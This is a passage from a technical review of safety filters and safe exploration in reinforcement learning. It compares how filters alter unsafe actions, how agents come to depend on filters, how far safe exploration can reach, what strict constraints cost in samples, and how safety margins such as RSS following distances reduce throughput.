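These results agree with the 2022 study. Agents trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and without it they did worse than agents with no safety training. The penalty prevented most of this dependence. Adding the filter to the penalty raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within sampling error. With random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap grew to about 4 points (91.7% for agents trained with both and 87.6% for those trained with the penalty alone), so filtered training may make a policy more robust.

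The penalty works less well when several robots share a space. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) tested CBF-RL without its filter in simulation. A single robot among four obstacles collided in 0–4% of episodes, depending on its sensors and dynamics. With three robots and four obstacles, the rate was 5–67%, and at most 12% of the robots reached their goals.

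They also found that SAC became severely dependent on the filter. After training with it, SAC collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was removed. They give two causes. The filter turns many different proposed actions into the same safe action, so SAC can assign a high value to a dangerous proposal that was never carried out. The filter also prevents near-collisions, so the agent gets little experience of the situations it will meet on its own.

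Their remedy addresses both causes. The agent learns values only for actions that the robots carried out. It also learns to imitate the filter's answers in artificial near-collision states, which requires no dangerous driving. In 1,800 test episodes without a filter, policies that used only local sensors had no collisions, and 93–100% of robots reached their goals. Policies that could observe the whole scene had collisions in 7–8% of episodes in the hardest setting.

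For robots that can change velocity instantly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a policy can stray. Let h be the distance from the edge of a safe set that includes a safety margin. The filter lets a robot approach that edge at a speed of at most αh. If the policy never exceeds this speed by more than ν, then

h ≥ −ν/α

at all times. With α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 m/s, the robot can cross the edge by at most 5 centimetres, so a larger margin would prevent a collision.

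It is hard to show that ν holds everywhere, because training makes the policy's errors small on average over the states it samples, but one large error elsewhere can still cause a crash. The paper's bound on the probability of a collision therefore assumes that training covered the states the robots will meet. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a policy does not inherit the guarantee of the filter it trained with. Even 1,800 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about one in 600, so an operator who needs absolute safety has to keep the filter on.

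## Does it matter how the filter changes an unsafe action?

How a filter changes unsafe actions can strongly affect how well an agent learns. Under the perfect-filter theorem, it does not affect the best return the agent could reach, so any loss from a poor choice is an adaptation cost. Learning also depends on whether the training data contains the action the agent proposed, the action the filter executed, or both. Krasowski and colleagues compared these options in a 2023 benchmark. Two later studies by members of the same research group explain why projection, a common method, can stall learning.

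### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters into three groups:

- **Replacement** swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it. The substitute can be a random safe action or the output of a fallback controller, as in the Simplex architecture.
- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal, as barrier and predictive filters usually do.
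- **Masking** removes the unsafe options before the agent chooses. If the actions form a list, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest. If they lie on a continuous scale, it can shrink the full range of actions to fit inside the safe range.

Suppose a car's action is a number from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), and only actions up to 0.5 are safe at the moment. The policy's proposals follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so 84% of them are unsafe. The table shows what the car does.

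| Method | Actions the car carries out |
|---|---|
| Replacement with a random safe action | 16% as proposed, 84% spread evenly from −1 to 0.5 |
| Replacement with a braking fallback | 16% as proposed, 84% full braking |
| Projection | 16% as proposed, 84% at exactly 0.5 |
| Masking by shrinking the range | all near 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 |

Random replacement makes the agent explore more but interferes with what it has already learned. Projection makes the agent try actions at the border of the safe range far more often than actions inside it. Masking preserves the pattern of the agent's own exploration.

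The masking row uses Krasowski and colleagues' formula, which requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. The mask therefore allows only actions from −0.5 to 0.5. This excludes a third of the safe actions, including full braking, and the added conservatism could reduce performance.

The methods also differ in what they require. A fallback controller needs only one safe action, while a mask needs the full set of safe actions. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem at every intervention. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave that problem without a solution, so they needed a fallback as well.

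### Four kinds of training record

The learning algorithm can store an intervention in four ways. In this example, the agent proposes 0.9, the filter executes 0.5, the reward is 3 and the penalty for an intervention is 1.

| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.9 | 3 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 0.9 | 2 |
| Executed action | 0.5 | 3 |
| Both | 0.9 and 0.5, as two entries | 2 and 3 |

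When the filter changes an action, the executed action earns the reward, but the policy did not choose it. This may be why PPO, an on-policy algorithm, failed at spacecraft docking when it trained on corrected actions. The usual remedy for such algorithms is to weight each entry by the current policy's probability of choosing the action, divided by the probability under whatever did choose it. *SafeExplorer* (2026) points out that this ratio is undefined if a deterministic fallback chose the action.

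Sources disagree about whether storing the proposed action is sound for on-policy learning. According to *SafeExplorer*, it causes bias when a recovery controller takes over, though not for Q-learning. Gros and colleagues proved that it gives an unbiased learning signal for a projected policy. The two claims may concern different goals, since the proof is about return with the filter in place.

Many algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates the return that will follow an action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training it on executed actions. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* gives a proof that such a critic estimates the value of the filtered behaviour, and argues that one trained only on proposals generally does not match what happened. But a critic trained on proposals is also consistent if we treat the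 filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do. Mixing the two approaches causes errors. A critic trained only on executed actions has no data on unsafe ones, so the algorithm must also filter the next action before using the critic to estimate its value.

### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues used two tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated quadrotor at a fixed point in a vertical plane. All the filters used the same safe set. The researchers trained SAC, DQN, TD3 and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions, using ten random seeds for each of the five algorithms. TD3 is an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy, which always gives the same action in the same state.

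None of the filters allowed a violation. Averaged over the algorithms, replacement with random safe actions earned more reward than projection or masking, and penalising interventions gave the best results for both replacement and projection. The table shows average rewards from the final quadrotor tests, where values closer to 0 are better.

| Algorithm | Replacement: proposed | Replacement: proposed + penalty | Replacement: executed | Projection: proposed | Projection: proposed + penalty | Projection: executed |
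|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Average | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.27 |

The choice of which action to record for training mattered most for PPO. When discrete PPO trained on executed actions under replacement, its reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter intervened at 82% of steps instead of 2%. For the three off-policy algorithms, the choice changed the reward by at most 0.04. Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the training curves that training on executed actions helps under projection. In the final tests, it helped only the off-policy algorithms, and only slightly.

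Replacement's advantage depended on choosing the substitute action at random. When a fallback controller chose it, the average was −0.23 without a penalty and −0.19 with one, only slightly better than projection. Krasowski and colleagues also cite a study of energy systems in which a fallback worked better than random actions, so which substitute is better may depend on the task. Results with masking varied by algorithm. TD3 got its best score, −0.16, but continuous PPO scored −0.43 and DQN −0.15.

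The pendulum was too easy to separate the methods. Almost every combination solved it, except PPO with projection and executed actions.

The benchmark is better for ranking filters than for measuring how much they reduce performance, because most of the unfiltered agents performed badly. Unfiltered SAC, TD3 and continuous PPO scored between −0.86 and −0.90 on the quadrotor, with violation rates of 94–96%. Unfiltered discrete PPO did learn the task and scored −0.11 without violations, the same as its best filtered version, so the best filter did not measurably reduce its performance.

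### Why projection can stall learning

Suppose the best action for the car is 0.3. If the agent proposes 0.8 or 0.9, projection turns both into 0.5 and both earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that 0.8 is closer to the best action. It can discover that lower actions earn more only by proposing one below 0.5. If its proposals have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens about once in 740 attempts.

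*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, by Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, calls this action aliasing. With several controls, the agent loses only part of the information. If the car also steers and the limit applies only to acceleration, projection leaves the proposed steering unchanged, so the agent can still learn to steer better. Where two limits meet, the agent may lose the information about both.

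Penalizing the agent by the size of the correction gives different rewards to unsafe proposals that the filter would change to the same action. If the penalty is the squared distance to the safe range and the upper limit is 0.5, a proposal of 0.9 is penalized by 0.16 and one of 0.8 by 0.09, so the agent learns to propose smaller values. In principle, this does not lower the return the agent can reach, because the best policy under the filter can propose only safe actions and avoid the penalty. But an agent that explores at random near a limit will sometimes cross it, so it may learn to stay further away.

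Replacement has the same problem, since 0.8 and 0.9 again lead to the same mixture of outcomes. Its advantage in the benchmark probably comes from causing fewer interventions. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that a projected action often takes the system to a state with few safe actions, so one intervention leads to the next. A random safe action is more likely to take it back to where the agent can act freely. With SAC, the filter intervened at about half of all steps when it used projection, but at only 5% when it used random replacement.

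### Filter in the environment or in the policy?

An engineer can make a projection filter part of the learning agent's environment or the last layer of its policy. In the first case, the agent has to discover the filter's effects through the rewards. In the second, the learning algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action, and uses this to update the policy.

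Markgraf and colleagues proved that both arrangements have the same best return. For A2C, an on-policy algorithm related to PPO, they also proved that every update is identical. A2C's critic estimates the value of states, not actions, and its policy update uses the probability of the proposed action in both arrangements, so A2C never needs to calculate how the filter responds to a change in that action.

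TD3 does differ between the two. It improves its policy by following the slope of the critic's estimate, and aliasing removes that slope in different ways:

- With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would give 0.8 and 0.9 the same value, so the slope would be zero. A real critic makes errors, and these can leave enough of a slope for learning to continue.
- With the filter in the policy, the algorithm multiplies the critic's slope by the filter's own rate of change. For any proposal above 0.5 that rate is exactly zero, so the update is zero however good or bad the critic is.

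The experiments covered the pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's battery and heat pump, and a navigation task in which an obstacle always stood between the robot and its goal. The researchers trained each version seven times and tried three remedies. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when the filter was in the environment. When the filter was in the policy, they added either a distance loss, which pulls each proposed action towards its filtered version, or a penalty critic, a second network that estimates all future penalties. The table gives TD3's mean returns, using the best of four penalty weights for each remedy.

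| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several training runs never converged. Adding a remedy made it match or beat the other arrangement. However, choosing the best of four weights favours the remedies, and the returns vary widely (by about 20 points on the navigation task), so the smaller differences may not be real.

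The better remedy depended on where the best safe action was. The distance loss can move a proposed action only to the border of the safe range. This is enough in the navigation task, where the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacle. For balancing a pendulum or quadrotor, the best action is usually well inside the safe range, and the penalty critic can move the policy there.

A penalty on interventions can also do harm. It raised A2C's return on the pendulum from −177 to −25, but lowered it on the navigation task from −19 to −22 at the smallest weight and −56 at the largest. At the largest weight, the filter intervened 100 times in every test run, compared with an average of 57 without a penalty.

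### Learning through a differentiable simulator

A differentiable simulator lets an algorithm calculate directly how an action affects the reward, but if a filter is used, the calculation must also include how the filter changes the action. Walter and colleagues tested two filters, projection and the ray mask, with SHAC, an algorithm of this kind. The ray mask moves every action towards the centre of the safe set in proportion to its distance from the centre. They also designed a hyperbolic ray mask, which moves safe actions less.

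In the car example, the safe range from −1 to 0.5 has its centre at −0.25. The three filters then give these results:

| Proposed action | Projection | Ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Both ray masks keep 0.8 and 0.9 distinct. They also change safe proposals, so they are not perfect filters. But in this example the agent can still reach every safe action by proposing a different action, so the masks have no conservatism cost.

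In their basic forms, neither projection nor the ray mask consistently matched unfiltered training. The returns below are for SHAC, averaged over the runs that converged.

| Filter | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Building energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | −157 | −114,164 |
| Projection | −8 | −333 | −89,167 |
| Ray mask | −8 | −251 | −8,793 |

Leaving out failed runs makes projection look better on the pendulum than it was. Two of the ten runs with projection never converged, compared with one without a filter. The pendulum has only one control, so projection can remove the learning signal completely. The gain on the energy task is weak evidence about filters, because SHAC was a poor choice there. Unfiltered PPO earned −2,739 in the runs that converged.

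Walter and colleagues then modified the filters:

- **Projection with a distance loss** matched unfiltered training, although one pendulum run still failed.
- **The ray mask with a distance loss** learned the quadrotor task faster than the basic version, but not as fast as SHAC without a filter.
- **The ray mask with its effect left out of the gradient calculation** closed the gap on the quadrotor, but five of the 30 runs across the three tasks failed. This shortcut can mislead the agent if the action with the highest reward is unsafe.
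- **The hyperbolic ray mask** did worse than projection on the balancing tasks. With a distance loss added, it was the best filter on the quadrotor and all its runs converged.

Other work avoids projection. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a network to turn the policy's output into an allowed action, which lets the agent explore the allowed range more evenly. The network can make mistakes, so an absolute filter would still have to check its output. Fallback controllers block the gradient completely because their action does not depend on the proposal. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) addresses this by shifting gradually towards safe behaviour as the safety margin shrinks, though starting the shift early may block some harmless actions.

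### Choosing a method for each type of algorithm

For on-policy algorithms such as PPO and A2C, the evidence favours storing the proposed action and treating the filter as part of the environment. A small penalty for interventions is worth trying but not always necessary. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on proposed actions without a safety penalty, and on their simplest system it almost reached the safe optimum. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead gives PPO a distance loss. With A2C, a loss of this kind beat the reward penalty on the pendulum but not on the quadrotor (−59 against −50).

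DQN, which chooses from a list of actions, did well with almost any method. Random replacement is the simplest method, provided the filter can check the options quickly. If a mask removes unsafe actions, the algorithm must also exclude them when it estimates the value of the next state.

For algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, designers should first try placing the filter in the environment. Placing it in the policy instead may improve the return if they add a distance loss or a penalty critic, but training this way took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long in Markgraf and colleagues' tests.

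The results for SAC conflict. It solved the pendulum with every filter in the 2023 benchmark, but in Walter and colleagues' version its return fell from −14 without a filter to −1,083 with projection and −424 with the ray mask. Walter and colleagues suggest that SAC relies too heavily on the probabilities of its own proposals, which no longer match what the system does. SAC is off-policy, but that does not guarantee it will learn well under a filter, so a designer should first compare filtered and unfiltered runs in simulation.

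Algorithms that learn through a differentiable simulator need either a filter that preserves the gradient or a distance loss to replace the gradient the filter removes. The choice may depend on computing time. On the pendulum, SHAC took about five times as long with projection as without a filter, and about ten times as long with the ray mask.

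## What does a filter keep an agent from discovering?

An agent that must never fail can try only the actions that its filter can already certify as safe. If the best behaviour lies beyond uncertified states, the agent may never find it. The perfect-filter theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the filter has the largest safe set from the start. Real filters start with a smaller certified region, and on a real machine the data needed to expand it must come from inside that region. The resulting loss is a conservatism cost, so more training removes it only if the certified region also grows. But a filter can also speed up discovery, because a run that doesn't end in a crash has more time to reach a reward.

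### The safely reachable set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) defines how far an agent can explore under a safety constraint. The agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. A state s is safe if its safety value q(s) is at least h, and the agent can measure q(s) only by visiting s. The method assumes that q changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, a property called Lipschitz continuity. Without some such assumption, measuring one state would give no information about any other.

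Let S be the states that the agent already knows to be safe, with q measured to an accuracy of ε. The agent may add a new state s if it meets three conditions:

- some state s′ in S has q(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two states;
- an action leads from S to s in one step;
- the agent can return from s to S through states that meet the first condition.

Each added state lets the agent take new measurements, which may show that more states are safe. When no more states qualify, the result is the safely reachable set, the largest set that any algorithm can classify as safe at this accuracy without visiting an unsafe state.

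Suppose a rover tips over on slopes steeper than 30°. It is driving along a canyon floor one cell wide, with cells 1 metre apart. The slope changes by at most 5° per metre, and the rover measures it to within 1°. On a 10° slope it has a margin of 20°, so it can certify ground as safe up to (20 − 1)/5 = 3.8 metres away, which covers the next three cells. It drives on, measures again and certifies more. On a 25° slope the margin is 5°, so it can certify only (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8 metres, which does not reach the next cell. The rover can never go further, even if the ground beyond levels out. If the designer had cautiously assumed that the slope could change by 10° per metre, the rover would have stopped at the first cell steeper than 19°.

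SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, estimates q with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of likely values for every state. It picks the state with the widest range among the certified states that might enlarge the set, then sends the agent there by the shortest safe path. Turchetta and colleagues proved that SafeMDP explores the whole safely reachable set without entering an unsafe state. This guarantee holds with high probability and only if L is large enough, so SafeMDP is not quite an absolute filter.

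*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) had earlier used the third condition, being able to return, to define safety in environments with uncertain dynamics. It showed that restricting an agent to the full set of policies guaranteed to be safe is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Its practical method allows only some of these policies, so exploration is safe but may not be the best possible.

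### SafeOpt and regions beyond a gap

SafeMDP extends SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015 for tuning settings such as the gains of a controller. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes a version for drones. The algorithm tracks the settings that are very likely to perform above a safety threshold. Among these, it identifies those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, and it tests the most uncertain ones.

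Suppose a gain is safe from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10. The best setting in the lower range is worth 70 points, and the best in the upper range, 8, is worth 90. If SafeOpt starts at 2, it will settle on the setting worth 70, because it cannot use measurements below 4 to establish that 8 is safe. An engineer could have set the gain directly to 8, so the 20-point difference is a real loss. By contrast, a rover loses nothing by failing to certify a plain behind an impassable ridge, since it could never have driven there safely.

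Newer versions have the same limit. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) proves that its algorithm comes within a chosen tolerance of the best setting in the reachable region, and states that an algorithm restricted to exploring the safe set cannot do better.

*GoSafe* (2021) can explore further because it tests uncertified controller settings on a robot and stops the experiment if the robot reaches the edge of the region of states known to be safe. A safety filter gives a learning agent the same freedom to try uncertified settings. GoSafe still finds only the optimum of its own safely reachable set, which may not be the global optimum.

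### What does zero violation cost in samples?

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how much data a learner needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible under a safety constraint. The decision process has S states and A actions. Each step earns a reward and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the expected discounted total of the safety scores must be at least b. The learner can use a simulator to get the result of any action in any state.

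Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs is

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) if the total score may fall short of b by up to ε,

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) if it may not fall short at all.

The first figure is the same as for learning with no constraint. The second is higher, and Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

The slack ζ, called the Slater constant, is the amount by which the safest policy's total score exceeds b. The table shows the effect for 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

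| Slack ζ | Small violations allowed | No violation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 million | 40 million |
| 1 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 0.5 | 10 million | 4 billion |

Halving the slack ζ quadruples the data needed. Because the learner's estimates contain errors, it has to aim for a stricter requirement, b + Δ. It can meet this by following the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of runs and the best policy in the rest. Each run with the safest policy may lose up to 1/(1 − γ) points of reward, so the average loss can reach Δ/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep this loss below ε, the learner has to estimate the safety score to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ. With γ = 0.9 and ε = ζ = 1, the allowed error is 0.1 instead of 1, and ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many samples.

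These bounds are only indirectly relevant to absolute filters. The constraint applies to the final policy's average score, and the learner can break any rule in the simulator. If the rule is that failures must never happen, even the safest policy cannot do better than zero failures, so the slack is zero and the formula gives no finite number. Absolute safety may still be learnable, because the formula is about estimating averages, whereas an absolute filter depends only on whether a failure is possible.

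*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies an agent that learns without a simulator, by acting in episodes of H steps. The agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if small violations are allowed and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if none are. Allowing no violations therefore multiplies the number of episodes by H²/ζ². The guarantee again covers only the policy returned at the end, which is a random mixture of the policies used in training. Individual training episodes can break the limit, and episodes that are safer than required offset them in the paper's total violation.

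Two papers extend the theory to other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers tasks that go on indefinitely and again finds that strict safety requires data in proportion to 1/(ε²ζ²). *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) treats several constraints at once, where the slack is the smallest margin by which the safest policy meets any constraint.

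### Safety at every trial

Safety during learning is simpler to analyze in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must find the best arm while keeping every trial safe with high probability. The learner can try an arm at less than full strength, as a doctor might give part of a dose, and one low strength is known to be safe for all the arms.

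The learner first tests every arm at this low strength until it has enough data to certify a region that includes the best safe choice. It then starts to narrow down the options. Shang and colleagues proved that this forced first phase adds a term to the number of trials.

The phase of weak trials can be long because each trial gives little information. At a tenth of full strength, the reward is a tenth as large but the measurement noise is unchanged, so the learner needs 100 times as many trials for the same precision. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) reduces the number of trials by testing each option at the highest strength proved safe so far, and raising that strength as the data improve.

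### The equilibrium between safe set and model

With a better model of the environment, an agent can certify a larger region as safe, and exploring that region provides data to improve the model further. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies where this loop ends. Its feasible zone is a safe set that lists permitted actions as well as states. Its uncertain model gives a set of possible next states for each action, which must include the true next state.

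The method, called safe equilibrium exploration, repeats two steps:

1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model. An action belongs to the zone only if every possible next state allows another action in the zone.
2. It tries every action in the zone and records the result. It then uses Lipschitz continuity to rule out possibilities outside the zone.

Suppose the state is a single number, L is 2, and a tested action leads to state 5. If an untested state-action pair is at distance 1 from the tested one, its next state must be between 3 and 7. If the model previously allowed anything from 2 to 9, the narrower range may be enough to certify the untested action.

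Yang, Zheng and Li proved that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. With finitely many states and actions, the process reaches an equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. The zone is then the largest one the model supports, and data from inside it cannot rule out anything more. This zone may still be smaller than the true largest safe set, but further exploration cannot enlarge it without new assumptions. They also proved that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it provide information about the outside, which is why such methods need continuity.

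They tested the method on three small simulated systems with discrete states. There were no violations in any of them.

| System | Rounds to equilibrium | Share of the largest zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Point pushed along a line | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The missing half of the pendulum's zone may be impossible to certify from the starting knowledge, or the method may have missed it because the experiments approximated the second step, which is too slow to compute exactly.

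How much the agent discovered depended heavily on what the designer assumed in advance. For the moving point, the true value of L was 1.73. With an assumed value of 1.90, the method still found the whole zone, in 10 rounds. With 2.00, an overestimate of 16%, it stopped after two rounds, having found 1% of the zone. Initial knowledge mattered just as much. In the main experiment, the method started with the exact dynamics in a small region of the state space around the resting point. Halving that region's radius cut the share of the zone it found from 100% to 0.4%.

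In practice nobody knows L exactly. Yang, Zheng and Li suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the zone is large enough, but never below the true value. An engineer has no certain way to tell when the estimate has reached the true value. They also describe a statistical estimate of L from existing data, but a filter that relied on it would no longer be absolute. The experiments measured the size of the zone, not the agent's return, so they do not show how much performance the missing parts of the zone would have added.

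### How shields help when rewards are rare

In many tasks an agent earns nothing until it reaches a goal. If it usually crashes on the way, it rarely gets a reward to learn from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a shield helps in such tasks. The experiments used six grid worlds where the agent could observe only part of its surroundings. In one, called Obstacle, the agent had to cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move would take it.

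The shield keeps a list of all the states the agent might be in and removes any action that could be unsafe in one of them. This requires information about which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. The shield also removes actions that could lead to a dead end, from which the agent might no longer be able to reach the goal. It therefore uses information about the task as well as about safety, which may account for part of its benefit.

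An agent choosing actions at random in Obstacle crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a simple on-policy algorithm, learned this task much faster with the shield. In another world, where patrolling robots could catch the agent, unshielded agents learned to hide in a corner and earned about −100, while the best policy earned 991. Giving agents the list of possible states without the shield also helped, but less.

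Carr and colleagues also removed the shield partway through training. In one version they switched it off suddenly. In the other they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally experienced the penalty for an unsafe action. The table gives the number of violations for REINFORCE with 5,000 training episodes, averaged over the six worlds.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
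|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually nearly eliminated the dependence on it that sudden removal had exposed, and the agents earned about as much reward as those that kept their shield. Some of the difference during learning may come from the shield being active for longer. Five violations after learning is too many for an operator who needs absolute safety, but gradual removal suits tasks where some failures are tolerable and the shield is too restrictive to keep.

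The shield made little difference in Evade, a world where the agent had to reach a door before a faster robot caught it. A random agent reached the door in about 1% of runs without the shield and 8% with it, so even shielded agents rarely saw a reward. The shield seldom blocked anything, and the actions it did block were unlikely to cause a collision.

The 2026 paper *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also includes a test with zero tolerance, in which an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The agent earned 1 point at the goal, lost 1 if caught and lost 0.01 at each step. Over five training runs, shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal. Unshielded agents never learned to avoid the adversary, and their rewards stayed low. The adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield assumed that it might make any move. The shielded agents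 learned the task despite this caution. The software generated the shield's model directly from the game, so the model was exact, but engineers rarely have an exact model of a real machine.

### When does each effect dominate?

A filter is most likely to speed up discovery when its model covers a good route to the goal and unfiltered agents usually fail before getting any reward. Obstacle met both conditions. If a random agent that lasts 12 steps on average were equally likely to crash at every step, fewer than 2% of its runs would last 47 steps. The advantage shrinks if failures are rare, as in Evade, or if the task is easy to learn without a filter. When Carr and colleagues let agents observe the whole grid, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six worlds without a shield.

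A filter's limit on discovery matters more when the filter has to learn what is safe from the agent's own data. The limit is most severe if the certified region starts small, the designer has to assume that conditions can change sharply over short distances, or the best behaviour lies beyond states with little margin. Learned models can shrink the margins, but only where they have data or a justified way to extrapolate. How the filter corrects actions also affects which parts of the certified region the agent explores.

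A filter that helps an agent in a short training run may hold it back in a long one. The filtered agent learns faster at first, but an unfiltered agent may eventually catch up, and the filter continues to limit what its agent can discover for as long as the certified region stays the same.

An accurate simulator largely removes the conflict between safety and exploration. An agent can crash in simulation without harm, so it can explore uncertified regions, and engineers can use the results to build a more permissive filter for the real machine. Where the simulator doesn't match the real machine, the agent still has to start from what its filter can certify.

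## How does the cost grow with the size of the safety margin?

A wider safety margin reduces performance gradually in some tasks and suddenly in others. When cars follow one another, each extra metre of gap lowers the road's capacity a little. When a robot has to pass through an opening, a margin barely affects performance until it blocks the opening, as the one-cell margin blocked the ledge beside the cliff. Designers also tend to assume the worst about each unknown separately, which can produce a larger margin than the combined risk requires.

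### Where margins come from

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 33.3 metres to stop. The table shows how much distance four kinds of uncertainty add, taken one at a time.

| Source | Assumption | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The brakes may deliver only 5 m/s² | 6.7 m |
| Sensor error | The true speed may be 0.5 m/s higher than measured | 1.7 m |
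| Delay | The brakes may respond 0.2 seconds late | 4.0 m |
| Behaviour of others | The obstacle is a pedestrian who may walk towards the car at 1.5 m/s | 5.0 m |

Together they lengthen the required distance by more than half. Real cars have many more unknowns. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres, slopes, curves and patches of ice among the things that can weaken braking. A car must also allow for the brakes of the vehicle ahead, which may have been upgraded.

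### The following-distance formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived its minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_f, while the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_r or harder. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third term is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

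Let both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², the gap is

20 + 1 + 40.3 − 25 = 36.3 metres.

If the designer assumes only 4 m/s², the third term rises to 60.5 and the gap to 56.5 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane carries 3,600 × 20/(d + 5) vehicles an hour.

| Assumed braking of the rear car | Gap | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
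| 8 m/s² | 26.3 m | 2,300 |
| 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
| 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 2 m/s² | 117 m | 590 |
| 1 m/s² | 238 m | 300 |

Lowering the assumed braking from 6 to 4 m/s² reduces the flow by 33%. In this example the flow is almost proportional to the assumed braking, because the front car's braking distance nearly cancels the response distance and the car's own length. The flow therefore falls gradually, with no threshold at which traffic stops.

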